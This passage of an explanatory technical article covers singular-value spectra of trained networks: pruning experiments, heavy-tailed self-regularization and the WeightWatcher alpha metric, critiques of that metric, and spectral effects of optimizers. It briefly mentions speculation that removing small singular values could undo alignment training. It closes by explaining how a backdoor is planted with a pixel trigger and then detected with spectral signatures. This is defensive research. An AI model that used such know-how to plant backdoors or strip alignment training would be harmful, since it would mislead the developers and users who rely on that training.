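It does not make the bulk disposable. Dewage and colleagues removed a random selection of singular values below their threshold from the attention matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, as many as they had counted above it. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 76.0% to 71.0%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four possible answers, it fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. In LLaMA-3-8B, they removed 7,013 such values from the value matrices alone, about a fifth of the total, and MMLU accuracy fell from 66.0% to 25.4%,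 the level of guessing. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the same model lost only three points. The low threshold makes this evidence stronger, because the removed values lie well below the true noise edge. (Some may have been outliers at the small end, and each result comes from a single random selection.)

The low threshold has the opposite effect on their main experiment. They removed all 112,458 outliers from Mistral-7B, and its scores on the three benchmarks fell close to chance. But these outliers were the top third of all singular values in the attention matrices, including a large part of what would be bulk under a correct edge. They also compared different models, removing outliers from Mistral and bulk values mainly from the LLaMA models. The experiment confirms that the upper part of the spectrum is essential, but it doesn't separate the effect of the true outliers from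 that of the other values removed.

A network can depend on weights that were never trained. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with the same design, but froze the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy and the other 53.5%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of the sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had been trained on the outputs of those particular random weights, so they stopped working when the weights changed.

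In any removal experiment, a drop in accuracy shows that the network relies on the removed part, which may be learned structure or leftover noise to which other layers have adapted. The vector tests and the comparison with the activations help to distinguish the two, but both can fail on a lazily trained layer. In another pair of classifiers, removing the smallest fifth of the singular values hardly affected a normally trained network but clearly harmed a lazily trained one.

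### Small singular values and fine-tuning

These results seem to conflict with a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues, who removed the smaller singular values from selected matrices of language models and found that accuracy sometimes rose. Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, had found in 2022 that the small singular values were important. Staats and colleagues noticed that Hsu's group had fine-tuned its models before removing singular values, while Sharma's group had tested its models without fine-tuning.

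To see whether this explains the disagreement, Staats and colleagues removed groups of singular values from every BERT matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning on BoolQ. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the variation between runs, but removing it afterward lowered accuracy significantly. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that, after fine-tuning, this tenth can be the third most influential of the ten. Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values and their vectors. They speculate that the training that makes a model follow its developers' intentions also works this way, and that removing small singular values could undo it.

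However, fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing small singular values only if they are removed beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that the fine-tuned model relies on its small singular values, but not that fine-tuning stored anything there. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. The vector tests shifted for small and intermediate singular values, which fits the inference that fine-tuning stored something there, but the shifts were small and the spectra barely changed.

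Borodin and colleagues tested the role of the singular values at a larger scale. They trained OLMo 2 models further on mathematics, instructions, program code or ordinary text, which made the models considerably better at mathematics but left their singular values almost unchanged. When they then restored the old singular values and kept the new singular vectors, the models performed just as well. The new skills came from rotations of the singular vectors, which no test based on singular values alone can detect.

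## What do heavy-tailed spectra say about a trained network?

In many large networks, the spectrum has no clear edge. The eigenvalues above the bulk thin out gradually, with a few very large ones at the end, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization on this pattern. Regularization is whatever keeps a network from merely memorizing its training examples, and according to the theory, ordinary training does this without an explicit penalty. If the theory is right, the shape of the tail shows how well a layer has learned, and it can be measured without training or test data.

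### Phases of training

Martin and Mahoney treat a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal, as in the spiked model, but allow the signal to grow until it dominates the noise. They distinguish five phases and a sixth, degenerate one.

| Phase | Spectrum | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko-Pastur law | Signal absent or too weak to show |
| Bleeding-out | Bulk, plus extra eigenvalues just above the edge | Signal near the threshold |
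| Bulk plus spikes | Bulk, plus a few eigenvalues far above the edge | Strong signal in a few directions |
| Bulk-decay | Poor fit to the bulk, heavy tail near the edge | Signal too complex for a few spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable fit and no edge | Strongly correlated signal, little noise |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Too much regularization |

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, illustrate the difference with two image classifiers. They retrained LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998, which has a layer with a 2450 by 500 matrix. Its eigenvalues fit the Marchenko-Pastur law up to about 3.5, a few more lie between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers reach almost 25. For a 4096 by 1000 matrix in AlexNet (2012), they found no Marchenko-Pastur curve that fits.

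They also moved a single small network through the phases. As they reduced the batch size from 500 to 2 examples, the spectra changed smoothly from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. A very strong penalty on large weights produced rank collapse. They speculate that all large, well-trained networks end up heavy-tailed.

A trained weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without unusually large individual weights, because the tail comes from how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the entries should therefore destroy it. Martin and Mahoney compare AlexNet's last layer with a random matrix whose entries follow a power law, and the two spectra look alike. But Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that the entries of real trained matrices are not heavy-tailed.

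### The tail exponent

The theory describes the tail by a single number, the exponent α in

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α),

where ρ is the density of the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. The link to singular values is easiest to see in an idealized case. Suppose the k-th largest singular value falls as k^(−s). The k-th eigenvalue then falls as k^(−2s), so the number of eigenvalues above a level λ is proportional to λ^(−1/(2s)). The density is the rate at which this number changes with λ, which adds one to the exponent:

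α = 1 + 1/(2s).

| s | α | 100th singular value, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.63 |

A smaller α means that the largest singular values are larger relative to the rest. At α = 2, the kth largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, so ranks 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 account for roughly equal shares of the squared norm. When α is smaller, a few directions account for most of it.

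In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) expect exponents (α) between 2 and 4 in well-trained layers, associate values near 2 with the best models, and treat values well above 6 as a warning. The rule of thumb that a good layer has an α between about 2 and 6 comes from these ranges.

### How WeightWatcher fits the tail

The main difficulty is to decide where the tail starts. If the fit starts too low, it includes the bulk, and if it starts too high, too few eigenvalues remain. WeightWatcher, the open-source tool behind these studies, uses a standard procedure by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman:

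1. Take the weight matrix of a layer and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, yields one matrix for each position in the filter.
2. Choose a candidate starting point λ_min and keep the n eigenvalues above it.
3. Find the α that makes these eigenvalues most probable. If the power law has no upper limit, the answer is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min). The studies cut the law off at the largest eigenvalue, which requires a numerical search instead.
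4. Measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the fitted and the observed distribution.
5. Repeat this for other starting points and keep the one with the smallest distance.

The tool averages α over the layers to describe a whole model. Doubling all the weights in a layer does not change the result. The precision of a layer's α depends on the number of eigenvalues in the tail. With 50 eigenvalues, the standard error of the simple formula is about 0.3 at α = 3 and 0.7 at α = 6. Martin and colleagues consider the method reliable for α between 2 and 4 and imprecise for large exponents, where they trust only that α is large.

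The procedure returns an exponent for any spectrum, including pure noise. In the 1024 by 256 noise matrix from the earlier sections, the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25. The simple formula gives an α of about 3.8 if the tail starts at 1 and about 6.8 if it starts at 1.5. A true power law would give the same exponent in both cases. An α in the recommended range is therefore weak evidence of structure unless the fit is good and the exponent is stable when the starting point moves.

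### Predicting accuracy without data

Martin and colleagues tested the theory on hundreds of public pretrained models by computing statistics from the downloaded weights and comparing them with published accuracies. Two of the statistics, the squared norm and the largest eigenvalue, measure only the size of the weights. The other two involve the tail. Weighted alpha, the main one, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results. The alpha-norm raises the eigenvalues to the power α and adds them up. For all four, smaller values should mean better models. The table gives the share of the variance in accuracy (R²) that each statistic explained in four series of image classifiers.

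| Series | Models | Squared norm | Largest eigenvalue | Weighted alpha | Alpha-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The correlations are high, but they provide little evidence about power laws. The largest eigenvalue alone did best in two of the four series. Most of the series are also very short, and their models differ mainly in depth. The deeper models are more accurate, so any statistic that changes steadily with depth would correlate well with accuracy. The 19 ResNet-1K models give the best evidence for weighted alpha, with an R² of 0.89 against 0.74 for the largest eigenvalue.

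A comparison of two language models favours the plain exponent. OpenAI's GPT and GPT2-small have the same design and number of layers, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better text. All four statistics wrongly rank GPT as the better model; weighted alpha, for instance, is 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT2-small. This happens because many of GPT's layers have unusually small weights, which improves its scores on the size measures. The plain exponents rank the models correctly, because GPT has many layers with very large α, while every layer of GPT2-small has an α of at most 6.

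Weighted alpha works within a series of good models but fails on a badly trained one. Martin and colleagues report that the plain average of α works less well within a series. Someone who doesn't already know how well a model was trained has no clear way to choose between the two metrics.

Other weight statistics predict accuracy too. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors that rank small image classifiers by accuracy using simple statistics of their weights, with an R² above 0.98. The paper also provides a collection of 120,000 such networks. Unlike α, these predictors must be trained on networks whose accuracy is known. Still, they show that weights contain a lot of information about accuracy that has no special connection with heavy tails.

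### Trends that reverse

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined about 150 image classifiers from a competition on predicting how well networks handle new data. The models came in groups, and those within a group had the same depth but different training settings, such as batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). This makes it possible to separate the effects of depth and training settings, which are mixed together in the public model series.

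Within every depth group, a smaller average α went with higher test accuracy, as the theory predicts. In one of the contest's two tasks, which had 54 models, pooling the groups reversed this trend. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which occurred because the groups with a larger average α were also more accurate, and these differences between depths outweighed the trend within each depth. The largest eigenvalue rose with accuracy within groups, contrary to classical learning theory, which associates smaller weights with better models. It fell with accuracy, as that theory predicts, only in the pooled data.

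Martin and Mahoney conclude that the size of the weights tracks coarse differences such as depth, while α tracks the effect of training settings. Weighted alpha combines the two, and the paradox disappeared when it was used. That may explain why it succeeded on the public series.

The trend within groups is better evidence for α than the earlier correlations, because depth cannot explain it. The trend also held in most groups of the other task, where training accuracy was misleading because models that fitted their training images more closely did worse on new ones.

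The reversal limits what α can show about a single downloaded model. An average α of 3.5 could be good for one architecture and poor for another, so a tester needs comparable models to know what is normal. Successful networks also differ in how α varies from layer to layer. Martin and colleagues found that it rises from about 2 to about 5 through the convolutional layers of VGG models, stays near 2 in most of a 152-layer ResNet, and fluctuates in DenseNets, reaching about 8 in some layers.

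### Is the tail a power law?

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but many other curves look nearly straight over a short range. Thamm and colleagues therefore used a stricter check, the Hill estimator, which averages the local slope of the cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes over neighbouring eigenvalues. If the tail follows a power law, a plot of this slope has a flat stretch.

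They found no such stretch in most of the networks they examined. One layer of VGG19 came closest. Its slope was about one at intermediate values but rose to about two among the largest, so no single exponent describes its tail.

Formal tests gave a similar result. Thamm and colleagues fitted a power law to each of eight layers and compared the quality of the fit with that of fits to 2,500 artificial data sets drawn from a true power law. They also checked whether a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better. Only a convolutional layer in a small network and the last layer of AlexNet passed. The other six had fitted exponents between 2.07 and 2.51, which would make them excellent layers by the usual rule. Thamm and colleagues therefore regard α as a heuristic summary of the spectrum rather than a real property of its tail.

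With a thousand or more eigenvalues, a test can reject a power law because of small deviations that hardly affect the fit, and α can predict accuracy even if the power law is only approximate. The objection is more serious for the theoretical interpretation. Martin and Mahoney borrowed their account of the heavy-tailed phase from random matrices with power-law entries, and if the tail has no fixed exponent, we cannot use α to identify the family of matrices a layer belongs to.

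### Theories that do not need an exact power law

Martin and Hinrichs try to derive a layer's quality rather than infer it from a fitted curve. Their semi-empirical theory, SETOL, treats the layer as a student learning from a teacher and uses statistical physics to express its expected quality in terms of the eigenvalues measured in the trained network. In SETOL, an ideal layer has α = 2, the boundary between learning that generalizes to new data and overfitting. A second condition is that the product of the suitably scaled eigenvalues in the tail should be about 1. This condition does not assume a power law, so it gives a separate check on where the tail starts. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two conditions agree well, both in a small three-layer network and in large public models.

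Hodgkinson and colleagues start from the repulsion between eigenvalues. In their model, the joint probability includes the difference between each pair of eigenvalues as a factor, raised to the power κ/N, where N is the number of eigenvalues. As the matrix grows, the spectrum tends to the Marchenko-Pastur law if κ grows without limit, and to a heavier-tailed spectrum from the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur family if κ stays finite. The theory predicts a power law with an exponential cut-off for weight matrices, so the bend that Thamm and colleagues saw in the Hill plots does not contradict it.

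A small κ represents structure. Hodgkinson and colleagues calculated which κ best approximates the eigenvalues of matrices made of n by n blocks, each m by m. For a thousand eigenvalues, with n = 100 and m = 10, an unstructured symmetric matrix has a κ of 1,000. If only the blocks on the diagonal are nonzero, κ drops to about 9, because eigenvalues from different blocks do not repel each other. A diagonal matrix has no repulsion and a κ of 0. The same family of distributions also reproduces the phases of training. They used an infinite κ for the first three phases, with added correlations to account for the spikes, then 5.5 for bulk-decay and 1.9 for the heavy-tailed phase.

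Taken literally, this explanation conflicts with the measured gaps between singular values. With a κ of 1.9 and hundreds of eigenvalues, the eigenvalues would barely repel each other, so small gaps would be common. But on a scale where 0 means the values are independent and 1 means they repel each other as strongly as in a noise matrix, the 22 trained layers that Thamm and colleagues studied scored between 0.79 and 1.04. Hodgkinson and colleagues present the family as an approximation, and it can describe the overall shape of a spectrum even if it gets the gaps wrong.

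### The free energy of the last layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, looked for a statistical reason why spectra should predict accuracy. They divide a network into its last layer and the features that feed it. Good features should make the training labels probable even when one averages over many possible last layers. The negative logarithm of this averaged probability is the Bayes free energy, and lower is better. Computing it normally requires the training data. But if the last layer fits its targets exactly, with the smallest weights that can do so, its weights contain enough information to compare models that learned from the same data. The free energy then becomes, up to terms that cancel in the comparison,

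F = (r/2) A − ½ ln G + ½ ln(2π/r).

A and G are the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and r sets how strongly the averaging favours small weights. The best choice is r = 1/A, which leaves

F = ½ ln(A/G) + constant.

The two means are equal only if all eigenvalues are equal, so the free energy measures how uneven the spectrum is.

Wilson and colleagues computed F for a large set of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71, much stronger than that of the older heavy-tail measures. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. These language model results are suggestive at best, because a random ordering of six models would give a correlation of −0.66 or lower about 9% of the time, and −0.77 or lower about 5% of the time. F did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers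 or for networks that randomly switch off inputs to the last layer during training (dropout), and the older measures failed on these too.

The formula does not obviously favour heavy tails. If a whole spectrum followed a power law, ½ ln(A/G) would be about 0.01 at α = 6 and 0.10 at α = 3, so the heavier tail would count as worse. The same is true of the High-Temperature family. Wilson and colleagues prove that, at the best ratio of κ to the rate of the exponential cut-off, F falls as κ rises. They describe a larger κ as a heavier tail, which is true if the cut-off stays fixed, but at a fixed ratio it makes the spectrum more even and leaves the average eigenvalue unchanged.

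Real spectra may not follow either formula, and the geometric mean depends strongly on the smallest eigenvalues, which do not affect α. The free energy and α may therefore predict accuracy for different reasons.

Wilson and colleagues also followed F while training a ResNet50, and it correlated with test error at 0.93 and 0.98 on two image sets. They took r from the weights at the point where test error was lowest, which uses test data and pulls the minimum of F towards that point. When they instead updated r at every stage, which gives the simple comparison of the two means, the correlation was poor.

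### Where heavy tails come from

One proposed cause of heavy tails is the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Near a minimum, each step multiplies a weight's deviation by a factor that depends on the current batch, then adds noise. Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The deviation usually shrinks, but one time in 1,024 it grows ten times in a row, by a factor of 58. Such runs are rare enough that the process stays stable, but they give it a power-law tail, in which the chance of exceeding a level t falls as 1/t. Kesten described this mechanism in 1973.

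The batch-size experiment fits this account because small batches make noisier steps, but they also mean more steps per pass through the data, so noise may not be the reason. Hodgkinson and colleagues also object that the mechanism in its present form produces heavy-tailed weights, whereas in real networks only the spectrum is heavy-tailed. They add that the mechanism seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

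The tail could instead come from the data. The covariance matrices of many image and text collections have power-law spectra, and Hodgkinson and colleagues show that such a tail passes to a network's features under fairly mild conditions. If the data were the only cause, all architectures trained on the same data would have the same exponent, but the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models were all trained on ImageNet and have different exponents. The architecture must also contribute, and the structured matrices with small κ are meant to capture this effect.

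Heavy-tailed spectra can arise without gradient noise. Kothapalli and colleagues obtained them in two-layer networks by taking large steps with gradients computed from all the training examples. One large step can push an outlier out of the bulk, as the earlier analysis of a single gradient step showed. Several large steps in changing directions can add outliers of different sizes, which together may look like a tail.

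A heavy tail can have several causes, and not all involve useful learning. Wang and colleagues' small network had heavy-tailed weights but still predicted worse than a constant guess. The tail exponent also depends on the optimizer, and it can change while the function the network computes stays the same.

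## Can the spectrum change while the function stays the same?

A network can compute the same function with different sets of weights. The tail exponent α correlates with accuracy in many collections of trained models, but if two networks with identical outputs can have very different spectra, α cannot be a property of the function a network computes. It could still reflect how the network was trained.

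### Rescaling layers and neurons

If the input of the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, grows by a positive factor b, so does its output. In a two-layer network one can therefore multiply the first weight matrix by b and divide the second by b without changing any output:

(1/b) W₂ ReLU(b W₁ x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ x).

With b = 10, the squared norm and the largest eigenvalue grow a hundredfold in the first layer and shrink a hundredfold in the second. α stays the same in both layers because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses this symmetry to prove that a layer's norm-based measures, including weighted alpha and the alpha-norm, can be made larger or smaller than any given value.

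Averaging over the layers does make a difference for some metrics, although they say it does not. Martin and colleagues averaged logarithms, so for the squared norm and the largest eigenvalue, the gain in one layer cancels the loss in the other. The average of weighted alpha still changes, by (α₁ − α₂) log b, so it can take any value unless the two layers have the same α.

Norms are unreliable even when nobody deliberately rescales the weights. *Position* (2025), an audit of measures meant to predict performance on new data, reports that path, spectral and Frobenius norms give different predictions after mild changes to the optimizer, even though accuracy remains stable.

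α is not safe from exact symmetries either. Each hidden neuron can have its own factor, as long as the next layer divides by it. Suppose the rows of W₁ are perpendicular and have length 1, so that all its singular values are 1. If the k-th row is multiplied by k^(−1/2), the singular values become exactly these factors, and α is 2. With k^(−1/10) instead, α is 6. The outputs are the same in all three cases. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network rescaled in this way, but anyone who can edit the weights of a ReLU network can change α at no cost in accuracy.

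### Replacing a layer with random numbers

Mason-Williams and colleagues based their argument against α on an observation by Zhang, Bengio and Singer rather than on this symmetry. The observation was that some layers of a trained network can be returned to random values with little effect on accuracy. These layers are called robust, and layers whose replacement ruins the network are called critical. A layer can be replaced by re-initialization, which restores its own starting values, or by re-randomization, which draws new values from the same distribution. Neither is a symmetry of the architecture, so one has to measure in each case whether the function stays the same.

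The experiment used 100 networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each network had five hidden layers of 512 neurons and therefore six weight matrices. Average test accuracy was 96.8%. The table shows the average α of each matrix after training and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when only that matrix was replaced.

| Matrix | α after training | Re-initialized | Re-randomized |
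|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

All six averages lie in the recommended range of 2 to 6, but the last one means little because that matrix has only ten eigenvalues and its α varied enormously between networks. After either kind of replacement, α scattered widely, mostly above 6. Its distribution was similar for both kinds, although one left most layers working and the other reduced every network to guessing. The group's earlier workshop paper, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (2025), reports rank correlations between α and accuracy for each matrix, all between −0.21 and 0.13.

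Random matrices can also fall into the recommended range by chance. In 10,000 untrained 512 by 512 matrices, the median α was 9.0, but 16.6% had an α between 2 and 6. Four layers in the range are much better evidence of training than one, because four independent random matrices would all fall in it only about once in 1,300 tries.

### Larger models

The starting weights of large public models are usually unavailable, so Mason-Williams and colleagues only re-randomized these models' weight matrices, one at a time, with ten random draws for each matrix. They used two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet34 and a vision transformer (ViT), and two sizes of GPT-2. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. Before re-randomization, each model's average α was between 3.4 and 4.3.

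| Model | Replaced matrix | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | α after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Query, key and value | 79.1% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| ViT | First feed-forward | 79.1% | 52.8% | 16.7 |
| ResNet34 | First convolution in a block | 73.3% | 2.5% | 22.6 |
| ResNet34 | Downsampling | 73.3% | 15.8% | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 | Query, key and value | 39.1% | 36.5% | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Query, key and value | 43.9% | 43.6% | 22.9 |
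| GPT-2 Large | Position embedding | 43.9% | 8.9% | 12.3 |

In ResNet34, 43% of the randomized downsampling matrices had an α in the recommended range, yet accuracy collapsed. In GPT-2 Large, overwriting any single query-key-value matrix with noise barely reduced performance, even though that matrix's α rose far above the range.

Knowing whether α was in the range hardly helped to predict the outcome. Only 8 of the 1,450 randomized matrices in GPT-2 Large had an α between 2 and 6. Seven of these left accuracy within 10% of its original value, but so did 97% of the others. In the small MNIST networks the shares were 44% and 39%. (The paper lists these figures as true and false positive rates, but they fit its own counts only if read this way.)

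Both kinds of replacement were possible in Pythia-1B because its starting weights are public. The intact model predicted 47.7% of tokens correctly. After re-initialization, average accuracy was between 33% and 43%, depending on the type of matrix, and it was almost the same after re-randomization. With either replacement, α averaged above 20 for every type of matrix, and no replaced matrix had an α in the recommended range.

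### Was α wrong about these layers?

α arguably gave the right result, since a matrix of random numbers contains no learned structure and an α of 23 correctly marks it as untrained. If the model works just as well without the trained matrix, either that matrix contained little important structure or the rest of the model can make up for its loss. The second explanation is plausible for transformers, where a skip connection carries each token's vector past every attention and feed-forward step, so the step that uses the random matrix is only one contribution among many.

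This answer works well for GPT-2 Large. The metrics Martin and colleagues proposed are also averages over whole models. Replacing one of the 145 matrices with noise raises the average α by only about 0.13 and hardly changes accuracy. But randomizing the position embedding raises the average by even less and destroys most of the model's accuracy.

The defence is harder to make for the MNIST networks. Their middle layers work with their own starting values but not with other random numbers, because the rest of the network has adapted to those values, much as in the classifier with frozen layers that Staats and colleagues trained. A layer reset to its starting values has no learned structure, so a high α describes its weights correctly, but the network still depends on it completely. α can at best detect the correlations that training adds to a matrix, and a layer's function may depend on random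 numbers that were there before training.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also gave new random weights the signs of the starting weights, which recovered part of the accuracy. They take this as evidence that the signs define a subnetwork that survives training. A simpler explanation is that the new weights resemble the starting weights, because uniform random numbers with matching signs have a correlation of 0.75.

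They recommend measures that use data. One counts how often neurons in the original and altered layers differ in whether they activate on test images, and its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.78. This measure also uses the original layer, so the comparison with α is uneven. Even without data, a simple distance between the old and new weights might distinguish re-initialized layers from re-randomized ones.

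By early December 2026, the heavy-tail researchers did not seem to have published a reply to the November paper, and their most recent work predates it. In 2025, Martin and Hinrichs derived the α metrics from a theory of learning. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) proposed another test that needs no data. It detects the onset of overfitting by randomizing the entries of each weight matrix. Neither work settles whether α should stay the same when a layer is replaced.

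### Training with a chosen spectrum

Replacing layers after training does not show whether a network needs a certain α to learn well. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by fixing every layer's singular values before training and training only the singular vectors. They chose singular values that gave an α of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and trained ten MNIST networks for each range. The networks with an α of 18 to 20 reached an average accuracy of 90.2%, and neither of the other two groups showed a statistically significant difference from them.

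All three groups did worse than the ordinary networks, which reached 96.8%. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the fixed singular values, which restrict what a network can learn. The experiment therefore shows that an α between 2 and 6 gives no advantage under this restriction, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

A companion experiment started all singular values at 1 and then allowed different parts of each matrix to change:

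| What training changed | Test accuracy | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10 |
| Singular vectors only | 95.5% | About 100,000 |
| Both | 97.5% | 34 |

The exponent of 100,000 doesn't describe a tail, since the singular values are all equal. The network with the α closest to the recommended range performed by far the worst, and the best had an α of 34. Most of the learning happened in the singular vectors, as in the language models that Borodin and colleagues trained further, but letting the singular values change as well added two percentage points.

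Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that trained networks usually have an α between 2 and 6 partly because of their starting weights. Among networks with artificial starting spectra, those that started with a higher α generally ended with a higher one, and some learned well and ended above 6. Those that started with an α between 1 and 3 failed to learn, perhaps because such steep spectra let only a few directions of the input through. The starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, because training brought α down to about 4 in 512 by 512 matrices, whose median α is 9.0 with standard starting values.

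### Muon and HTMuon

The optimizer also affects the spectrum. Most optimizers keep a running average of the gradient, called momentum. Muon, which Moonshot used to train its language model Kimi K2, replaces every singular value of the momentum matrix UΣVᵀ with 1, so the update is UVᵀ. Each step then moves the weights equally far along every singular direction.

Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HTMuon*, argue that this keeps heavy tails from forming in the weights and so limits the quality of the model. Their variant, HTMuon, raises the singular values to a small power p instead:

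update = U Σ^p Vᵀ, with p = 0.125.

At p = 0 the update is the same as Muon's, and at p = 1 it is the same as in ordinary gradient descent with momentum. If one singular value is a hundred times another, HTMuon reduces the ratio to 1.8, which is a mild change from Muon's ratio of 1. For momentum whose singular values fall as k^(−1/2), HTMuon's update has an α of 9, compared with 2 for the momentum itself.

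They trained small LLaMA-style models on web text and measured perplexity (lower is better). AdamW is the variant of Adam most commonly used to train language models.

| Optimizer | 60M parameters | 135M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 31.85 | 23.33 | 16.96 | 15.11 |
| Muon | 28.80 | 22.23 | 16.81 | 14.33 |
| HTMuon | 27.88 | 21.25 | 16.79 | 14.17 |

HTMuon gave most layers a smaller α than Muon did and had lower perplexity at every model size, as the heavy-tail theory predicts, although the gap was only 0.02 at 350 million parameters. (At one billion, HTMuon's update replaced Muon's only at every fifth step.) But Muon clearly beat AdamW, even though Pang and colleagues say Muon suppresses heavy tails. Their main text compares Muon's α with those of HTMuon and another variant, COSMOS, but not with AdamW's, so it does not establish that Muon had a lighter tail than AdamW.

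The results for COSMOS are mixed. In one comparison it had a smaller α and a lower perplexity than Muon. In the tuned comparisons at 60 and 135 million parameters, however, it trailed HTMuon by 1.07 and 1.04, while Muon trailed by 0.92 and 0.98, which suggests that COSMOS was slightly worse than Muon at those sizes.

HTMuon's advantage may not come from the heavier tails. In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) improved Muon with the opposite change. They measured how large a step along each singular direction of the momentum would most reduce the loss on held-out text. The best step was small along the top direction and several times as large along most of the others. Their optimizer therefore keeps the top direction at Muon's scale and enlarges the rest. It needed 13% to 24% fewer training tokens than Muon to reach the same loss. This result does not directly contradict the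 theory, because Wu and colleagues studied the spectrum of the updates rather than the α of the finished weights. But it does show that Muon can be improved without making its updates more heavy-tailed.

### Replacing LayerNorm

A change in architecture provides a clearer counterexample. Transformers usually contain LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and variance. Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, replaces it with an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into a fixed range. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, compared the two in GPT-2-style models of five sizes. The largest had 3.78 billion parameters and gave these results after training on 118 million tokens of text:

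| | LayerNorm | DyT |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 5.44 | 4.04 |
| Layers in the power-law range | 63% | 92% |
| Validation loss | Baseline | 27.9% higher |

By the usual rule, the DyT model looks better trained, but it predicts text much worse. DyT had the lower average α in nine of ten combinations of model size and amount of data, but its effect on the loss varied. With one million tokens, it lowered the smallest model's loss by 27% because it prevented the model from memorizing its training text. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss at all five model sizes. Verma's explanation is that DyT's bounded activations impose structure on the weights whether or not the model has learned more.

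These models were trained on far less text than is usual for their size, and the difference in loss for the largest one was no longer significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. But the difference was in the same direction at the four smaller sizes.

### Comparing models with the same training recipe

Each of these counterexamples changes something that the earlier comparisons held roughly constant, by replacing layers after training, prescribing the singular values, or changing the optimizer or the architecture. They do not refute the trend that Martin and Mahoney found among contest networks of equal depth. α can still help to rank models within such a group, but a given average α does not correspond to a fixed level of performance.

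An unusual α in a single layer may be more informative. None of the 360 randomized query-key-value matrices in GPT-2 Large had an α between 2 and 6. If one query-key-value matrix in an otherwise ordinary model has an α of 20, training may have barely changed it, or someone may have overwritten it. One would still have to run the model to find out whether this harms it.

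## How do spectral signatures find poisoned training examples?

The spectral-signature method picks out individual poisoned training examples, which an attacker planted to create a backdoor. It uses mathematics similar to that of the weight tests described so far, but applies it to the network's internal activity when processing its own training data. The method therefore needs the suspect training data as well as the trained network. At a given layer, each training example produces a list of numbers, called its representation. Stacking these lists gives a table whose singular values can be studied like those of a weight matrix.

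*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed the method for people who train their own network on data from an outside source. In one example, the attacker changes one pixel to grey in each of several photographs of planes and labels the photographs as birds. A network trained on this data still recognizes ordinary planes but classifies planes with the grey pixel as birds.

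### Why a trigger separates the data

The "bird" class now contains real birds, plus planes with a grey pixel. The planes look like members of another class, so only the pixel reliably indicates their "bird" label. Training strengthens the network's response to the pixel until it outweighs the response to the plane's features. In the later layers, the poisoned images then share a large component that the birds lack, which moves their mean representation away from that of the birds.

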